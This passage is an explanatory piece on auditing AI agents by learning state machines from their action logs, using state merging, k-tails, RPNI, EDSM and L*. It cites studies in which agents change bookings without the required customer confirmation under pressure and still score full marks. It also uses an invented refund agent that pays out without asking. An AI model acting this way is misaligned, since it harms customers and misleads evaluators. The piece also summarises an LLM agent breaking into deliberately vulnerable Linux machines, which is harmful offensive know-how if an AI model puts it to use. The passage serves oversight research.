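# Inferring automata from AI agents' action logs: what state merging and L* guarantee in a black-box audit

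## Finite automata as models of what an agent does

Automata learning reconstructs a finite-state machine from a system's outward behaviour. A learning program uses recordings of the system's inputs and outputs, or runs its own experiments, and produces a diagram of states and transitions that accounts for the observed behaviour. The method has a decent record on conventional software. _A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean_ (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) lists some of the problems it has uncovered: security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and violations of the standard in implementations of SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. During 2026 researchers applied the method to AI agents. An auditor without access to an agent's prompts, code or model can still observe its behaviour, and a state machine describes that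 behaviour compactly, in a form that can be searched for forbidden paths.

### Agents, traces and logs

An agent is a language model and the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. That software, called the harness, includes the prompts, tool list, memory, retry rules and guardrails. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, a request to run a named function such as an order lookup, the harness runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model working together. An audit also examines the two together. If a refund goes out too early, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the model requested it or a retry rule triggered it.

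A trace is the ordered record of what an agent received and did in one session. A log is a collection of traces, usually with timestamps. The order within a trace matters because many rules for agents are about order, and checking only the final result can miss violations of them. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) tested this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. With cooperative customers, an agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 did so every time. When the simulated customers were told to push back once with "just do it and stop asking", the same agent made changes without a yes in 29 of 128 runs, and an agent running gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 conversations with violations still received full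 marks because the final state of the database was correct. Sikaroudi added the pressure to the benchmark, so these rates don't estimate how often deployed agents break the rule, but they aren't needed to show that the scoring can miss violations.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap on a larger scale. It ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries and scored outcome and process separately. Of the 840 runs, 55.5% reached the right outcome but failed the process check. Strict grading must account for some of that figure, since a single failed checklist item, however minor, fails the run.

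*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. In one four-step trace, the agent discovers that it may run any command as administrator and then opens an administrator's shell. A security analyst can follow every step of this trace and still not know whether the approach always works or which observations influenced the agent. *ATLAS* also presents a state model learned from 20 traces on the same machine. In that model, the agent used the permission immediately in 30% of cases and ran more exploratory commands first in the rest.

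### Two kinds of automaton

The simplest finite-state machine is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), introduced it as a black box that answers yes or no to questions, where a question is any finite sequence of symbols. Formally a DFA has five parts:

- a finite set of states Q
- a finite set of symbols Σ, the alphabet
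- a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol
- an initial state q₀
- a set F of accepting states, contained in Q

The machine starts in q₀, reads the sequence one symbol at a time and changes state according to δ. It accepts the sequence if it finishes in a state from F.

Sikaroudi's software enforces the airline's confirmation rule with two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". A customer message with a yes in it leads to "confirmed", and any other customer message leads back to "chatting". We can model the rule as a DFA with the alphabet *yes*, *other* (any other customer message) and *write* (a change to the database). The DFA needs a third state, "broken", which it enters on a *write* while in "chatting" and never leaves. With "chatting" and "confirmed" as the accepting states, it accepts the sequence *other, yes, write* and rejects *yes, other,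 write*, which contains the same three events in a different order.

A DFA accepts or rejects a sequence but produces no output at each step. Rabin and Scott deliberately dropped the output function of earlier definitions to keep theirs simple. An agent produces an output at every step, so a Mealy machine, which keeps the outputs, is a better model. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) defines a Mealy machine as a finite set of states Q with an initial state q₀, a finite set of inputs I, a finite set of outputs O, and two functions. For each state and input, the transition function δ gives the next state and the output function λ gives one output. An input sequence therefore produces an output sequence of the same length.

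An agent's inputs come from outside its loop, as user messages and tool results, and its outputs are tool calls and replies. Some agents are required to give one output per input. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, allows the agent at most one tool call at a time and forbids it to combine a tool call with a reply to the user. If an agent makes several calls at once, the automaton must represent them with a single output symbol.

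The definition rests on two assumptions that a real agent may violate. One is determinism, which means that the same state and input always give the same output. Anthropic warns developers in its guide that agent behaviour varies between runs, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues account for such variation by attaching probabilities to their transitions.

The other is finiteness. An agent with bounded memory is strictly a finite-state machine, but that doesn't help much, since each possible text in its memory might count as a separate state. Rabin and Scott wrote that a real machine may have billions of internal states, but that the number "is not important from the theoretical standpoint". It matters a great deal to an auditor, who needs evidence of each state from a log or an experiment before adding it to the model. Describing events more coarsely makes the approach feasible. In *Automata from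 Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) translated every message in twelve public collections of agent traces into a symbol and needed only 6 to 42 symbols per collection. A small alphabet doesn't guarantee a small machine, since an agent could be counting something, but it does rule out the worst case of a separate state for every possible text.

### What a state is, seen from outside

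An outsider can observe histories and what follows them, but never a state. John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the 1950s that these observations are enough to define the states. Take a set L of sequences, for instance those that respect the confirmation rule. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation z, the sequence uz belongs to L exactly when vz does. A state is then a class of equivalent histories. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, some DFA recognises L if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such DFA has exactly one state per class.

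In the airline example, the histories *yes* and *other, other, yes* are equivalent because any continuation either keeps both within the rule or makes both break it. The histories *yes* and *other* are not equivalent, because adding *write* keeps the first within the rule but makes the second break it. Mascherbauer and Aichernig call a continuation that separates two histories in this way a distinguishing suffix. All histories that already contain a violation form a third class, since no continuation can undo a violation. These three classes are the three states above.

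Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, give the corresponding theorem for Mealy machines, with outputs in place of membership. Histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the last output after uw equals the last output after vw. Their wording covers all continuations, but w has to be non-empty here, because otherwise two histories would count as different whenever the agent's most recent output differed, even if it behaved identically afterwards.

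### The refund agent

The table below shows an invented refund agent that is small enough to check by hand. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building training data for tool-using agents, describes a typical support case as a lookup, an error, a clarification, a retry, the reading of an order, a confirmation and then the action. The refund agent keeps the core of that sequence.

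The automaton has four inputs. *Request* is a customer's message asking for a refund, and *yes* is the customer's confirmation. *Eligible* and *error* are the possible results of an order lookup. The four outputs are LOOKUP (call the lookup tool), ASK (ask the customer to confirm), REFUND (call the refund tool) and NONE (any response that does not advance the refund). Each cell in the table gives the output and then the next state.

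| State | Situation | *request* | *eligible* | *error* | *yes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | start | LOOKUP, q1 | NONE, q0 | NONE, q0 | NONE, q0 |
| q1 | lookup pending, no error so far | NONE, q1 | ASK, q4 | LOOKUP, q2 | NONE, q1 |
| q2 | lookup pending after one error | NONE, q2 | ASK, q4 | LOOKUP, q3 | NONE, q2 |
| q3 | lookup pending after two errors | NONE, q3 | ASK, q4 | **REFUND, q0** | NONE, q3 |
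| q4 | waiting for confirmation | NONE, q4 | NONE, q4 | NONE, q4 | REFUND, q0 |

In a normal session the inputs *request, eligible, yes* produce LOOKUP, ASK, REFUND. The agent retries the lookup after the first and second errors. The bold cell shows the defect, which is that after a third error in a row the agent issues a refund without confirmation and without having learned whether the order was eligible. An ignored input between two errors does not reset the count, because it leaves the state unchanged. Such a defect could get into a harness when somebody writes a fallback so that customers don't wait while the order database is down.

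The table shows that five states are enough, and no smaller machine behaves the same way. By the Myhill-Nerode argument, a machine is minimal if every state is reachable and any two states give different outputs on some input sequence. All five states here are reachable. Only q0 answers *request* with LOOKUP, and only q4 answers *yes* with REFUND. The sequence *error, error, error* distinguishes the other three states. It produces LOOKUP, LOOKUP, REFUND from q1; LOOKUP, REFUND, NONE from q2; and REFUND, NONE, NONE from q3.

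In a trace, the agent enters either q2 or q3 by the same visible step, an *error* answered with LOOKUP, and only the next *error* distinguishes the two states. An agent without the defect, which retried after every error, would need only three states, because q1, q2 and q3 would be one state. The two extra states therefore exist only because of the defect, and a learner that merges q1, q2 and q3 produces an automaton that lacks the defect.

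### Learning from a log and learning by asking

There are two ways to infer a table like this one from behaviour. Passive learning works from a fixed log, without querying the system, typically by merging points in the traces that look like the same state. *Model Learning*, a survey by Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), reports that its main weakness is incomplete logs, because the model will be wrong wherever the log misses some behaviour. Cho and colleagues note that agent logs also contain only positive examples, things the agent did, and no examples of things it would never do. Active learning chooses inputs and observes the system's responses. Its best-known algorithm, L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, returns the smallest correct automaton provided that all its questions are answered truthfully, including whether the automaton it proposes is correct.

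Suppose the refund agent's lookups fail one time in twenty, independently. Three failures in a row then occur in one refund request out of 8,000, so a log of a few hundred sessions will most likely contain no unconfirmed refund. Real outages come in clusters, which makes the sequence more common on bad days and rarer on all others. Recoveries from errors can be scarce even in data that people build for the purpose. Among the 34,772 candidate traces of Hu and colleagues, only 10.0% contained a usable decision after a genuine error. An experimenter with full control over the inputs can instead try all 4⁴ = 256 input sequences of length four, exactly one of which, *request, error, error, error*, triggers the unconfirmed refund from a fresh start.

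### The audit question

Does the agent ever refund without asking, and could an outsider find out?

Given the table, the first half is routine. Rabin and Scott proved that an algorithm can decide whether a finite automaton accepts at least one sequence. An auditor can write "a refund without a preceding question and a yes" as a DFA and run it in step with the agent's machine. The algorithm then searches for a sequence that reaches the forbidden state, though with only five states the auditor can do this by eye.

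The second half is harder because the outsider doesn't have the table and controls only some of the inputs. Someone playing the customer can type *request* and *yes* as often as they like, but *eligible* and *error* come from the developer's order database. The customer sees the question and eventually the money, but not the LOOKUP outputs.

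## Obtaining a log and choosing the alphabet

A learned automaton can contain only events that somebody recorded. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes the fullest raw trace of an agent as containing its actions, its tool calls and their outputs, timestamps, call identifiers and intermediate states. Usually only whoever runs the harness has all of this, while everyone else who deals with the agent keeps some part of it.

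Suppose the refund agent works for an online shop. One company hosts the shop's order database and another handles its payments. In one session the agent shows the defect by paying without asking after the lookup fails three times. The table shows what each party has on record afterwards.

| Party | Record of the session |
|---|---|
| Shop | *request*, LOOKUP, *error*, LOOKUP, *error*, LOOKUP, *error*, REFUND |
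| Database host | LOOKUP, *error*, LOOKUP, *error*, LOOKUP, *error* |
| Payment company | REFUND |
| Customer | *request*, REFUND |

### Who holds which record

If the shop built the harness itself and buys only the model from an AI company, it can log every tool call without that company's help, because the calls pass through its own software. The log may lack the model's reasoning. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failed agent runs, describes a preprocessor that extracts the reasoning from a separate field only when that field is available. An automaton of tool calls doesn't need the reasoning. A model update partway through the log would be a bigger problem, because the learner would fit one automaton to the behavior of two different agents.

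The database host sees an agent that tries three times and then stops. A model learned from these records counts errors correctly and appears to show a sensible retry limit, because the records don't include the refund. The payment company sees only the refund, so its model has a single transition, and confirmed and unconfirmed refunds look identical. Together, the companies could find the defect by searching for refunds on orders whose lookups all failed, but they would need to match order numbers, align their timestamps, and have a reason to cooperate.

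A customer can detect violations from the chat alone, because the rule under audit mentions only a question, a yes and a refund, and the customer sees all three. Someone who receives a refund without being asked first has found a violation and can prove it without an automaton. But the customer can't see the cause in the chat. If lookups fail one time in twenty, the same *request* leads to a question 7,999 times out of 8,000 and straight to a refund once, so a model learned from chats has a random choice where the agent has an error counter. Enough chats are also hard to collect, because people rarely complain about getting a refund too easily.

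### What the law and the White House accord add

An official auditor takes no part in the agent's sessions and so depends on a law that requires someone to keep the logs and hand them over. The EU's AI Act imposes these duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires the systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, who puts the system on the market, and the deployer, who uses it, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 21, an authority can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

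None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the sensitive areas that the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to the recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than lawmakers had expected.

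Even then, a shop's refund agent will probably stay outside these duties. Annex III doesn't list refunds, and under the same recitals, a system that only assists users or makes a service more efficient has no safety function. Where the duties do apply, Article 12 names the purposes of the log, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation. It doesn't require a record of every tool call and result, so an auditor might receive a lawful log that leaves out the failed lookups.

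The closest American counterpart is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. It provides for outside audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies have since accepted, none of which is a deadline for the auditors to finish. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

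The auditors are to assess whether the companies' internal controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord defines neither who qualifies as an auditor nor what independence requires. Desai heads a firm that sells such assessments and would presumably gain from stricter rules, but the objection still seems fair. For the refund agent, the gap is different. The commitments concern developers' controls over their own models, and none of those with a date gives anyone access to the logs of a shop that runs an agent on such a model. A product that Desai mentions comes closer. The accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC now offer a standard examination of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its agents, though it is voluntary for businesses.

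### Splitting the log into sessions

Learning algorithms treat every trace as starting from the same state. A real log is often one long stream of events from many customers, which someone has to split into traces. Splitting it incorrectly can give the learned automaton behaviour that the agent doesn't have.

Suppose two customers write at the same moment, and each customer's lookup fails twice before succeeding. Their events alternate in the stream. Without session identifiers, the log shows four errors in a row, and the agent appears to answer each one with LOOKUP. A learner would conclude that the agent retries after a third error. The agent never does, so interleaving two sessions in which it worked correctly has removed the defect from the model.

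Cutting the log in the wrong place is as bad. If the logging software opens a new session after ten minutes of inactivity while the harness continues the old conversation, the cut may fall right after a second error. The new trace then begins in q3, and its first event, an *error*, leads to REFUND, whereas the same event leads to NONE in the true start state. Joining two sessions does no harm if the first ended in a refund, since the agent is then back in q0. But if the first customer left without answering the question, the joined trace shows LOOKUP as the response to a *request* in q4, which contradicts the agent's table.

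The session identifier that the harness writes is the best basis for splitting a log into traces. A database host without one can group lookups by order number, but this merges separate sessions when a customer asks about the same order twice. Splitting the log at long gaps in activity is the last resort. Some agents carry memory from one session to the next, so their sessions have no common start state, and the whole history of one customer has to count as a single trace.

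### What the abstraction function has to preserve

After the splitting, the abstraction function α translates each raw event into a symbol, but inputs and outputs must first be paired correctly. The preprocessor in *From Anomalies to Failures* attaches each tool result to the call that produced it, which suits a reader who wants to know what an action achieved. A Mealy machine of the agent instead needs each result paired with the action that the agent took in response. In a normal refund session, the pairs are *request*/LOOKUP, *eligible*/ASK and *yes*/REFUND.

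A deterministic agent stays deterministic after the translation only under a condition. Let h be a history of raw events that ends with an input, α(h) its translation symbol by symbol, and out(h) the agent's next action. Then for any two histories h and h′:

if α(h) = α(h′), then α(out(h)) = α(out(h′))

In words, whenever two histories look the same after encoding, the agent's next step has to look the same as well.

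The refund agent fails this condition as soon as the encoding drops the error symbol. Suppose α translates both *eligible* and *error* into a single symbol, *result*. Out of 8,000 refund requests, with one lookup in twenty failing, an auditor should expect to see this:

| Lookup | Results returned | Agent asks | Agent looks up again | Agent refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 | 0 |
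| 2nd | 400 | 380 | 20 | 0 |
| 3rd | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 |

All the randomness comes from the database, but the encoding makes it look like the agent's, so every row resembles the toss of a weighted coin. The model is still somewhat useful because it shows that the unconfirmed refund occurs only after the third lookup. But the auditor would report that the agent skips the question 5% of the time at that point, for no visible reason. Language models do vary between runs, so the developer could accept this finding without investigating further.

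An auditor can easily search a log for conflicts, which are identical encoded histories followed by different next actions. In this example, *request, result* occurs 8,000 times, with two different responses. A conflict means that the alphabet is too coarse or that the agent is random. To find out which, the auditor searches the raw text for a difference between the cases that led to each response. Here, the word "error" would distinguish them.

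An absence of conflicts proves little, however. Suppose α keeps order numbers, so that the first message becomes *request 48213* and the lookup result *eligible 48213*. In a log of 300 sessions about 300 different orders, no two traces share their first symbol, so no history occurs twice and the conflict check passes. The learner gets 300 separate branches with no evidence that any two of them pass through the same state. The next customer's first message isn't in the alphabet, so the model cannot follow even the first step of a new session. Experiments also become harder, because attaching 100 order numbers to each of the four inputs raises the number of sequences of length four from 256 to 25.6 billion.

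Deleting the order numbers also loses information, since the auditor can no longer see when the agent looks up one order and refunds another. Usually the auditor only needs to know whether the two numbers match. Splitting the refund symbol into two output symbols, REFUND-SAME and REFUND-OTHER, records this and adds only one symbol to the alphabet.

### Fixed rules

The simplest abstraction function is a short list of rules. Cho and colleagues apply theirs in order of priority. If a message carries a tool call, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise, the symbol comes from an explicit action tag or, if there is none, from the command at the start of a code block. If nothing matches, the symbol combines the sender's role (system, user, assistant or tool) with the type of content. Anyone who runs these rules on the same log gets the same symbols, which is very useful when a developer disputes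 a finding.

The rules don't account for meaning. On the refund agent, they would separate LOOKUP from REFUND by tool name, but they would probably give both lookup results the same symbol, because both are text from a tool. This is the encoding that made the agent look random. Somebody who understands the shop has to add the rule "if the lookup returned an error, write *error*".

Cho and colleagues tested several levels of detail and found that replay fitness, the share of a trace's symbols that a model can follow, stayed at 0.999 or above on every dataset. This suggests that their method is stable, but it can't guide the choice of alphabet, because coarser symbols make traces easier to follow and a single symbol for everything would give perfect fitness. Their test of failure prediction is more informative. An alphabet of bare roles gave noticeably different results from the default only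 on datasets where it had three symbols or fewer.

### Categories made by a language model

Tool names don't help with an agent whose only tool is a command line, because everything of interest is inside the command. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore let a language model invent the alphabet in *ATLAS*. Their agent, HackingBuddyGPT, attacked each of 12 vulnerable Linux machines 20 times, with at most 20 turns per run. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash drove the agent and afterwards also encoded the traces, in three stages:

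1. It reads batches of interactions from all the runs and proposes categories. An action category describes what the agent did and may name a target. An observation category combines the value of the output with the thing it concerns, as in EXPLOITABLE_FILE or DISCOVERY_SUID.
2. It receives the full list of categories and merges those that mean the same.
3. It goes through each run again and assigns every step a pair of categories from the merged list. If the answer is malformed, the software asks again.

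The software also marks the last observation of each run as a success or a failure. Alergia, an algorithm that merges states by comparing frequencies, then turns the 20 encoded traces for a machine into one probabilistic model.

The paper illustrates two of the resulting models, one with 57 states and one with 41, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to 7. For the first, they kept only the shortest paths to success. The reduced model shows that the agent always explores first and that the crucial step is reading the shell's command history. For the second, they kept the most likely transitions, removed states that cannot lead to success, and collapsed groups of states that lead back to one another. Collapsing states can hide important steps; here, one of the collapsed groups contains the reading of a file that mattered for the break-in.

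Both full models are based on little data. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns give at most 400 steps, or an average of about seven for each of the 57 states.

To test whether the models contain usable knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues gave hints from them to two much smaller language models, ministral-8b and ministral-14b. Each small model attacked each machine five times under every condition, for 60 runs per cell.

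| Hints | Successes, 8b | Successes, 14b |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 |
| most common path to success | 1 | 7 |
| short strategy of 2–3 steps, written by a larger model | 5 | 7 |
| longer guide, written by a larger model | 5 | 13 |
| one suggestion at a time, following the automaton | 17 | 23 |

The step-by-step hints clearly helped. In that condition, the software tracks the small model's position in the automaton, proposes the next command and asks the model to classify the output. The 14b model broke into six of the 12 machines this way. The other rows are harder to interpret. The 8b model succeeded five times with the short strategy, all on one machine, and five times with the longer guide, again all on one machine, so 60 runs amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests. The step-by-step software also blocks repetition and detects dead ends, which might help a small model even if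 the automaton is poor.

An auditor needs evidence that the automaton describes the original agent correctly, and better hints would not provide it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report comparing the categories with a human's labels or testing the automata on new runs of the same agent. They leave user studies, other kinds of agent and long traces to future work, and invite others to investigate how to validate such models.

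In the third stage, the language model labels each step with the whole run as input, so the label of an early step can depend on how the run ended. In the refund agent's log, it might label a lookup "failed refund attempt" because an unconfirmed refund came later. The automaton would then seem to predict the refund from a label that was itself based on the refund. An auditor can avoid this by fixing the list of categories and labelling each event from that event and earlier ones only. Labelling the log twice and counting the disagreements would also show how far α departs from being a function, which would always give the same input the same label.

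### Refinement driven by traces

The remaining approach starts coarse and adds distinctions where the agent's behaviour requires them. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a decision tree. At each tool call, the software takes a snapshot of selected variables inside the agent, such as whether the tests passed or how many files it has written. The tree sorts the snapshots by yes/no questions, and each leaf becomes a state of the model. The tree abstracts states rather than events, but the same procedure can refine an alphabet.

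The tree picks the question that best predicts the next tool call. For a set B of snapshots and a question π that divides it into B₁ (yes) and B₀ (no), the information gain is

IG(B, π) = H(A | B) − (|B₁|/|B|) · H(A | B₁) − (|B₀|/|B|) · H(A | B₀)

where H(A | B) is the Shannon entropy of the next action A within B, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Splitting stops when no question gains more than a set minimum.

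This procedure works well at first on the refund agent. The 8,000 requests above produce 8,420 lookup results, and the uncertainty about the agent's next action, counting ASK as an action, is about 0.288 bits. Asking whether the result is an error removes 0.286 bits of that uncertainty. Asking whether the order number is even would remove almost none of it. The procedure therefore recovers the error symbol and ignores the order numbers without needing anyone who understands refunds.

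Splitting by information gain does worse on the defect. Of the 421 errors, 420 lead to another lookup and one leads to a refund. The entropy of the next action after an error is therefore only 0.024 bits, and splitting on the number of earlier errors can gain no more than that. If the minimum gain were 0.05 bits, for example, the tree would stop and treat all errors alike. Information gain favors distinctions that matter often, but an auditor is frequently looking for one that matters once in 8,000 sessions. The prototype has a minimum because lowering it lets the tree split on accidental patterns.

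The evidence for *TriCEGAR* is still slight. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 traces of random file operations and another 1,000 with planted anomalies. Their software detected unusual trace lengths and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but the ratios produced many false alarms, and they give no rates. The method is also hard for an outsider to use, because the developer chooses the variables and the software takes its snapshots inside the harness. An auditor without access to the harness can only ask questions about the visible events.

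The step that would correct a bad abstraction is planned but not yet built. A program would search the learned model for a path to a violation and check whether any recorded trace follows it. If none does, the program would treat the path as an artefact of the abstraction and split the state responsible. Koohestani and colleagues state explicitly that this gives no guarantee about behaviour that nobody has observed. A path without a matching trace may be an artefact, or it may be something the agent would do but hasn't done yet. If the auditor has access to the live agent, it makes sense to try the path before splitting the state.

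## Merging states in a log

Once the log is divided into sessions and encoded as symbols, the auditor can build an automaton from it. Most algorithms for this start by writing all the traces into one tree and then merging nodes that look like the same state. Each merge can add behaviour that was never recorded, which lets the model cover more than the log but can also introduce errors.

Suppose the auditor has ten sessions of the refund agent from a day when the order database was returning errors. The log contains only the agent's actions, to keep the example small. In six sessions the agent did LOOKUP, ASK, REFUND. In three it needed two lookups, and in one it needed three. No session had three errors in a row, so the log doesn't contain the defect.

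### From ten nodes to four states

A prefix tree has one node for every distinct beginning of a trace, including the empty one. These ten traces happen to give ten nodes. The letter in each node's name stands for the agent's last action and the digit for the number of lookups so far. The number in brackets is how many traces pass through the node.

```
start (10) -- L1 (10) -- A1 (6) -- R1 (6)
               |
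              L2 (4)  -- A2 (3) -- R2 (3)
               |
              L3 (1)  -- A3 (1) -- R3 (1)
```

As a model, the tree only restates the log. Björklund, Björklund and Martens point out in *Learning Algorithms* that the tree also never converges, because every new kind of session adds nodes.

Now suppose a learner decides that L1 and L2 are the same state. The edge from L1 to L2 becomes a loop, and determinism forces everything else. The merged state has two ASK edges, one to A1 and one to A2. A DFA allows only one, so A1 and A2 must merge, and then R1 and R2. The merged state also has two LOOKUP edges, the loop and the edge to L3, so L3 joins as well and brings A3 and R3 with it. This chain of forced merges is called folding. A single decision has reduced ten nodes to four states:

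| State | LOOKUP | ASK | REFUND |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | looking up | – | – |
| looking up | looking up | asked | – |
| asked | – | – | refunded |
| refunded | – | – | – |

The four-state model replays all ten traces, but it also accepts sessions with four lookups or four hundred. It implies that the agent can retry forever and always asks before it refunds. Neither is true of the real agent, and an auditor who trusted the model would clear the agent.

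*An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs*, a 2016 paper that uses state merging as a component, presents merging as generalization because it enlarges the set of accepted sequences. State-merging algorithms differ mainly in their criterion for merging. Cho and colleagues use one of the simplest, merging all nodes reached by the same action. On the ten traces, this directly produces the four-state model. The resulting model always has one more state than the alphabet has symbols.

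If the log had contained the rare session, with three LOOKUPs and then REFUND, the state "looking up" would gain a REFUND edge. The auditor would conclude that the agent can refund without asking after any lookup, even the first. The defect is real, but the auditor would be wrong about when it occurs, and the developer could refute the finding by pointing to thousands of first lookups with no such refund. Cho and colleagues also finish with a clean-up step that drops any transition seen exactly once in the whole log, unless its state has no other way out. If the log contained only one such session, this step would remove the REFUND edge and the auditor would miss the defect.

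### k-tails: comparing the next few steps

By the Myhill-Nerode argument, two histories belong to the same state if they allow exactly the same continuations. No log contains every continuation, so the k-tails algorithm (Biermann and Feldman, 1972) merges two nodes if they have the same continuations in the log up to k steps. It needs the traces and a value for k, but no negative examples.

With k = 1, L1 and L2 merge because the log has both LOOKUP and ASK after each of them. L3 stays separate because only ASK follows it. But the merged state has one LOOKUP edge to itself and another to L3, so a program that must produce a deterministic model has to merge L3 too, which gives the four-state model again.

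With k = 2, the three lookup nodes stay separate because at most two more LOOKUPs followed L1, one followed L2, and none followed L3. The resulting automaton has six states and no loop, and it accepts exactly the three kinds of session in the log. Its limit of three lookups is correct only because the log happens to include a session with three. If no session had needed more than two, the limit would have been two.

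If the log contained the rare session, looking two steps ahead (k = 2) would help the auditor. REFUND could then follow L3, and LOOKUP, REFUND could follow L2, so the model would correctly place the unconfirmed refund after the third lookup. But the auditor doesn't know in advance how large k must be. If the fallback refunded after six lookups instead of three, keeping L1 and L2 apart would require k = 5. A larger k also leaves more states in the model, because fewer nodes share longer futures. On the airline traces of τ²-Bench, Cho and colleagues got 38 states with k = 1 and 732 with k = 2.

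### RPNI: merging until a negative example objects

Oncina and García's RPNI (1992), short for regular positive and negative inference, takes two sets of sequences. The automaton must accept all the positive ones and reject all the negative ones. Guha, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms*, set out a version in four steps:

1. Build the prefix tree from the positive examples.
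2. List all pairs of nodes in a fixed order, with shorter beginnings first and alphabetical order among beginnings of equal length.
3. Take the next pair, merge the two nodes and fold until the automaton is deterministic again.
4. Keep the merge if the automaton still rejects every negative example. Otherwise undo it. Go back to step 3 until no pairs remain.

Suppose somebody reliable has told the auditor that the agent never produces three particular sessions: ASK, REFUND; a bare REFUND; and LOOKUP, REFUND. On the ten traces, RPNI then begins like this:

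| Attempted merge | A sequence the result would newly accept | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with start | ASK, REFUND | undo |
| A1 with start | REFUND | undo |
| A1 with L1 | LOOKUP, REFUND | undo |
| L2 with start | ASK, REFUND | undo |
| L2 with L1 | LOOKUP four times, ASK, REFUND | keep |

After the fifth attempt, folding has reduced the tree to the four states above. RPNI needs three more negative examples to keep the last state separate: the empty session, LOOKUP alone, and LOOKUP followed by ASK. Without them, nothing in the data marks a session ending at those points as incomplete.

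None of these negative examples prevents the loop. One with four lookups would, and L1 and L2 would then remain separate states. RPNI makes every merge that the negative examples allow, so two states stay separate in the final automaton only if some negative example rules out merging them.

Without negative examples, RPNI keeps every merge and ends with a single state that accepts any sequence of the three actions. Cho and colleagues instead report thousands of states on most of their agent logs, but those figures come from their own implementation, which had a two-minute limit and merged almost nothing without negative examples. Neither the single-state automaton nor the larger ones are much use to an auditor.

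### EDSM: merging where the evidence is strongest

RPNI's fixed merging order is a weakness when the log is sparse, because most pairs of nodes then look compatible only for lack of contradicting evidence. A wrong early merge constrains all later ones, so mistakes accumulate. Rodney Price's evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) instead starts with the merges that have the most evidence behind them. The method made him one of two winners of the contest described in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998).

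EDSM scores a merge by how many labels it checks against each other. A label is the "accept" or "reject" mark at the end of an example. Each group of nodes that the merge and its folding would join adds its number of labels minus one to the score, or zero if it has no labels. If any group contains both "accept" and "reject" labels, the merge scores minus infinity. The program carries out the best-scoring merge, recomputes the scores and repeats until no valid merge remains.

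In the tree of ten traces, only R1, R2 and R3 have labels, all of them "accept". Merging L2 with L1 brings these three nodes together and scores 2. Merging L1 with the start state also brings them together and scores 2, although the resulting automaton would let the agent ask for confirmation before looking anything up. If ASK, REFUND is included as a negative example, the second merge scores minus infinity. EDSM therefore needs both positive and negative examples, as RPNI does. Without negatives, no merge can fail, and the program keeps merging until one state remains, as Cho and colleagues found on their agent logs.

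Price's reasoning for the method shows how much rests on the negatives. Let a learner perform m merges, each of which passes t independent comparisons, and let p be the probability that one comparison exposes a wrong merge. The confidence d that all the merges are right is then

d = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^m

For a machine with 64 states and two symbols, m is at most 65. With p = 1/2 and ten comparisons per merge, the confidence is about 0.93. In a log of positive examples, every label is "accept", so no comparison can reveal a conflict, and p and d are both zero however many traces the auditor collects.

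Even with negatives, the method needs a lot of data, and it fails abruptly when there is too little. Lang and colleagues tested an early version of EDSM on random machines with about 64 states. It typically predicted the labels of new strings with 99.6% accuracy when given 2,499 labelled strings, but did little better than chance when given 1,521. The strings were random, and random strings cover a machine's states far more evenly than customer interactions do.

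### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold proved in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) that no learner can identify every regular language from positive examples alone. In his model, a learner receives an endless stream of examples and revises its guess after each one. It succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on a correct automaton, even if it can't detect that it has done so. The result applies to streams called texts, which contain only positive examples and eventually include all of them.

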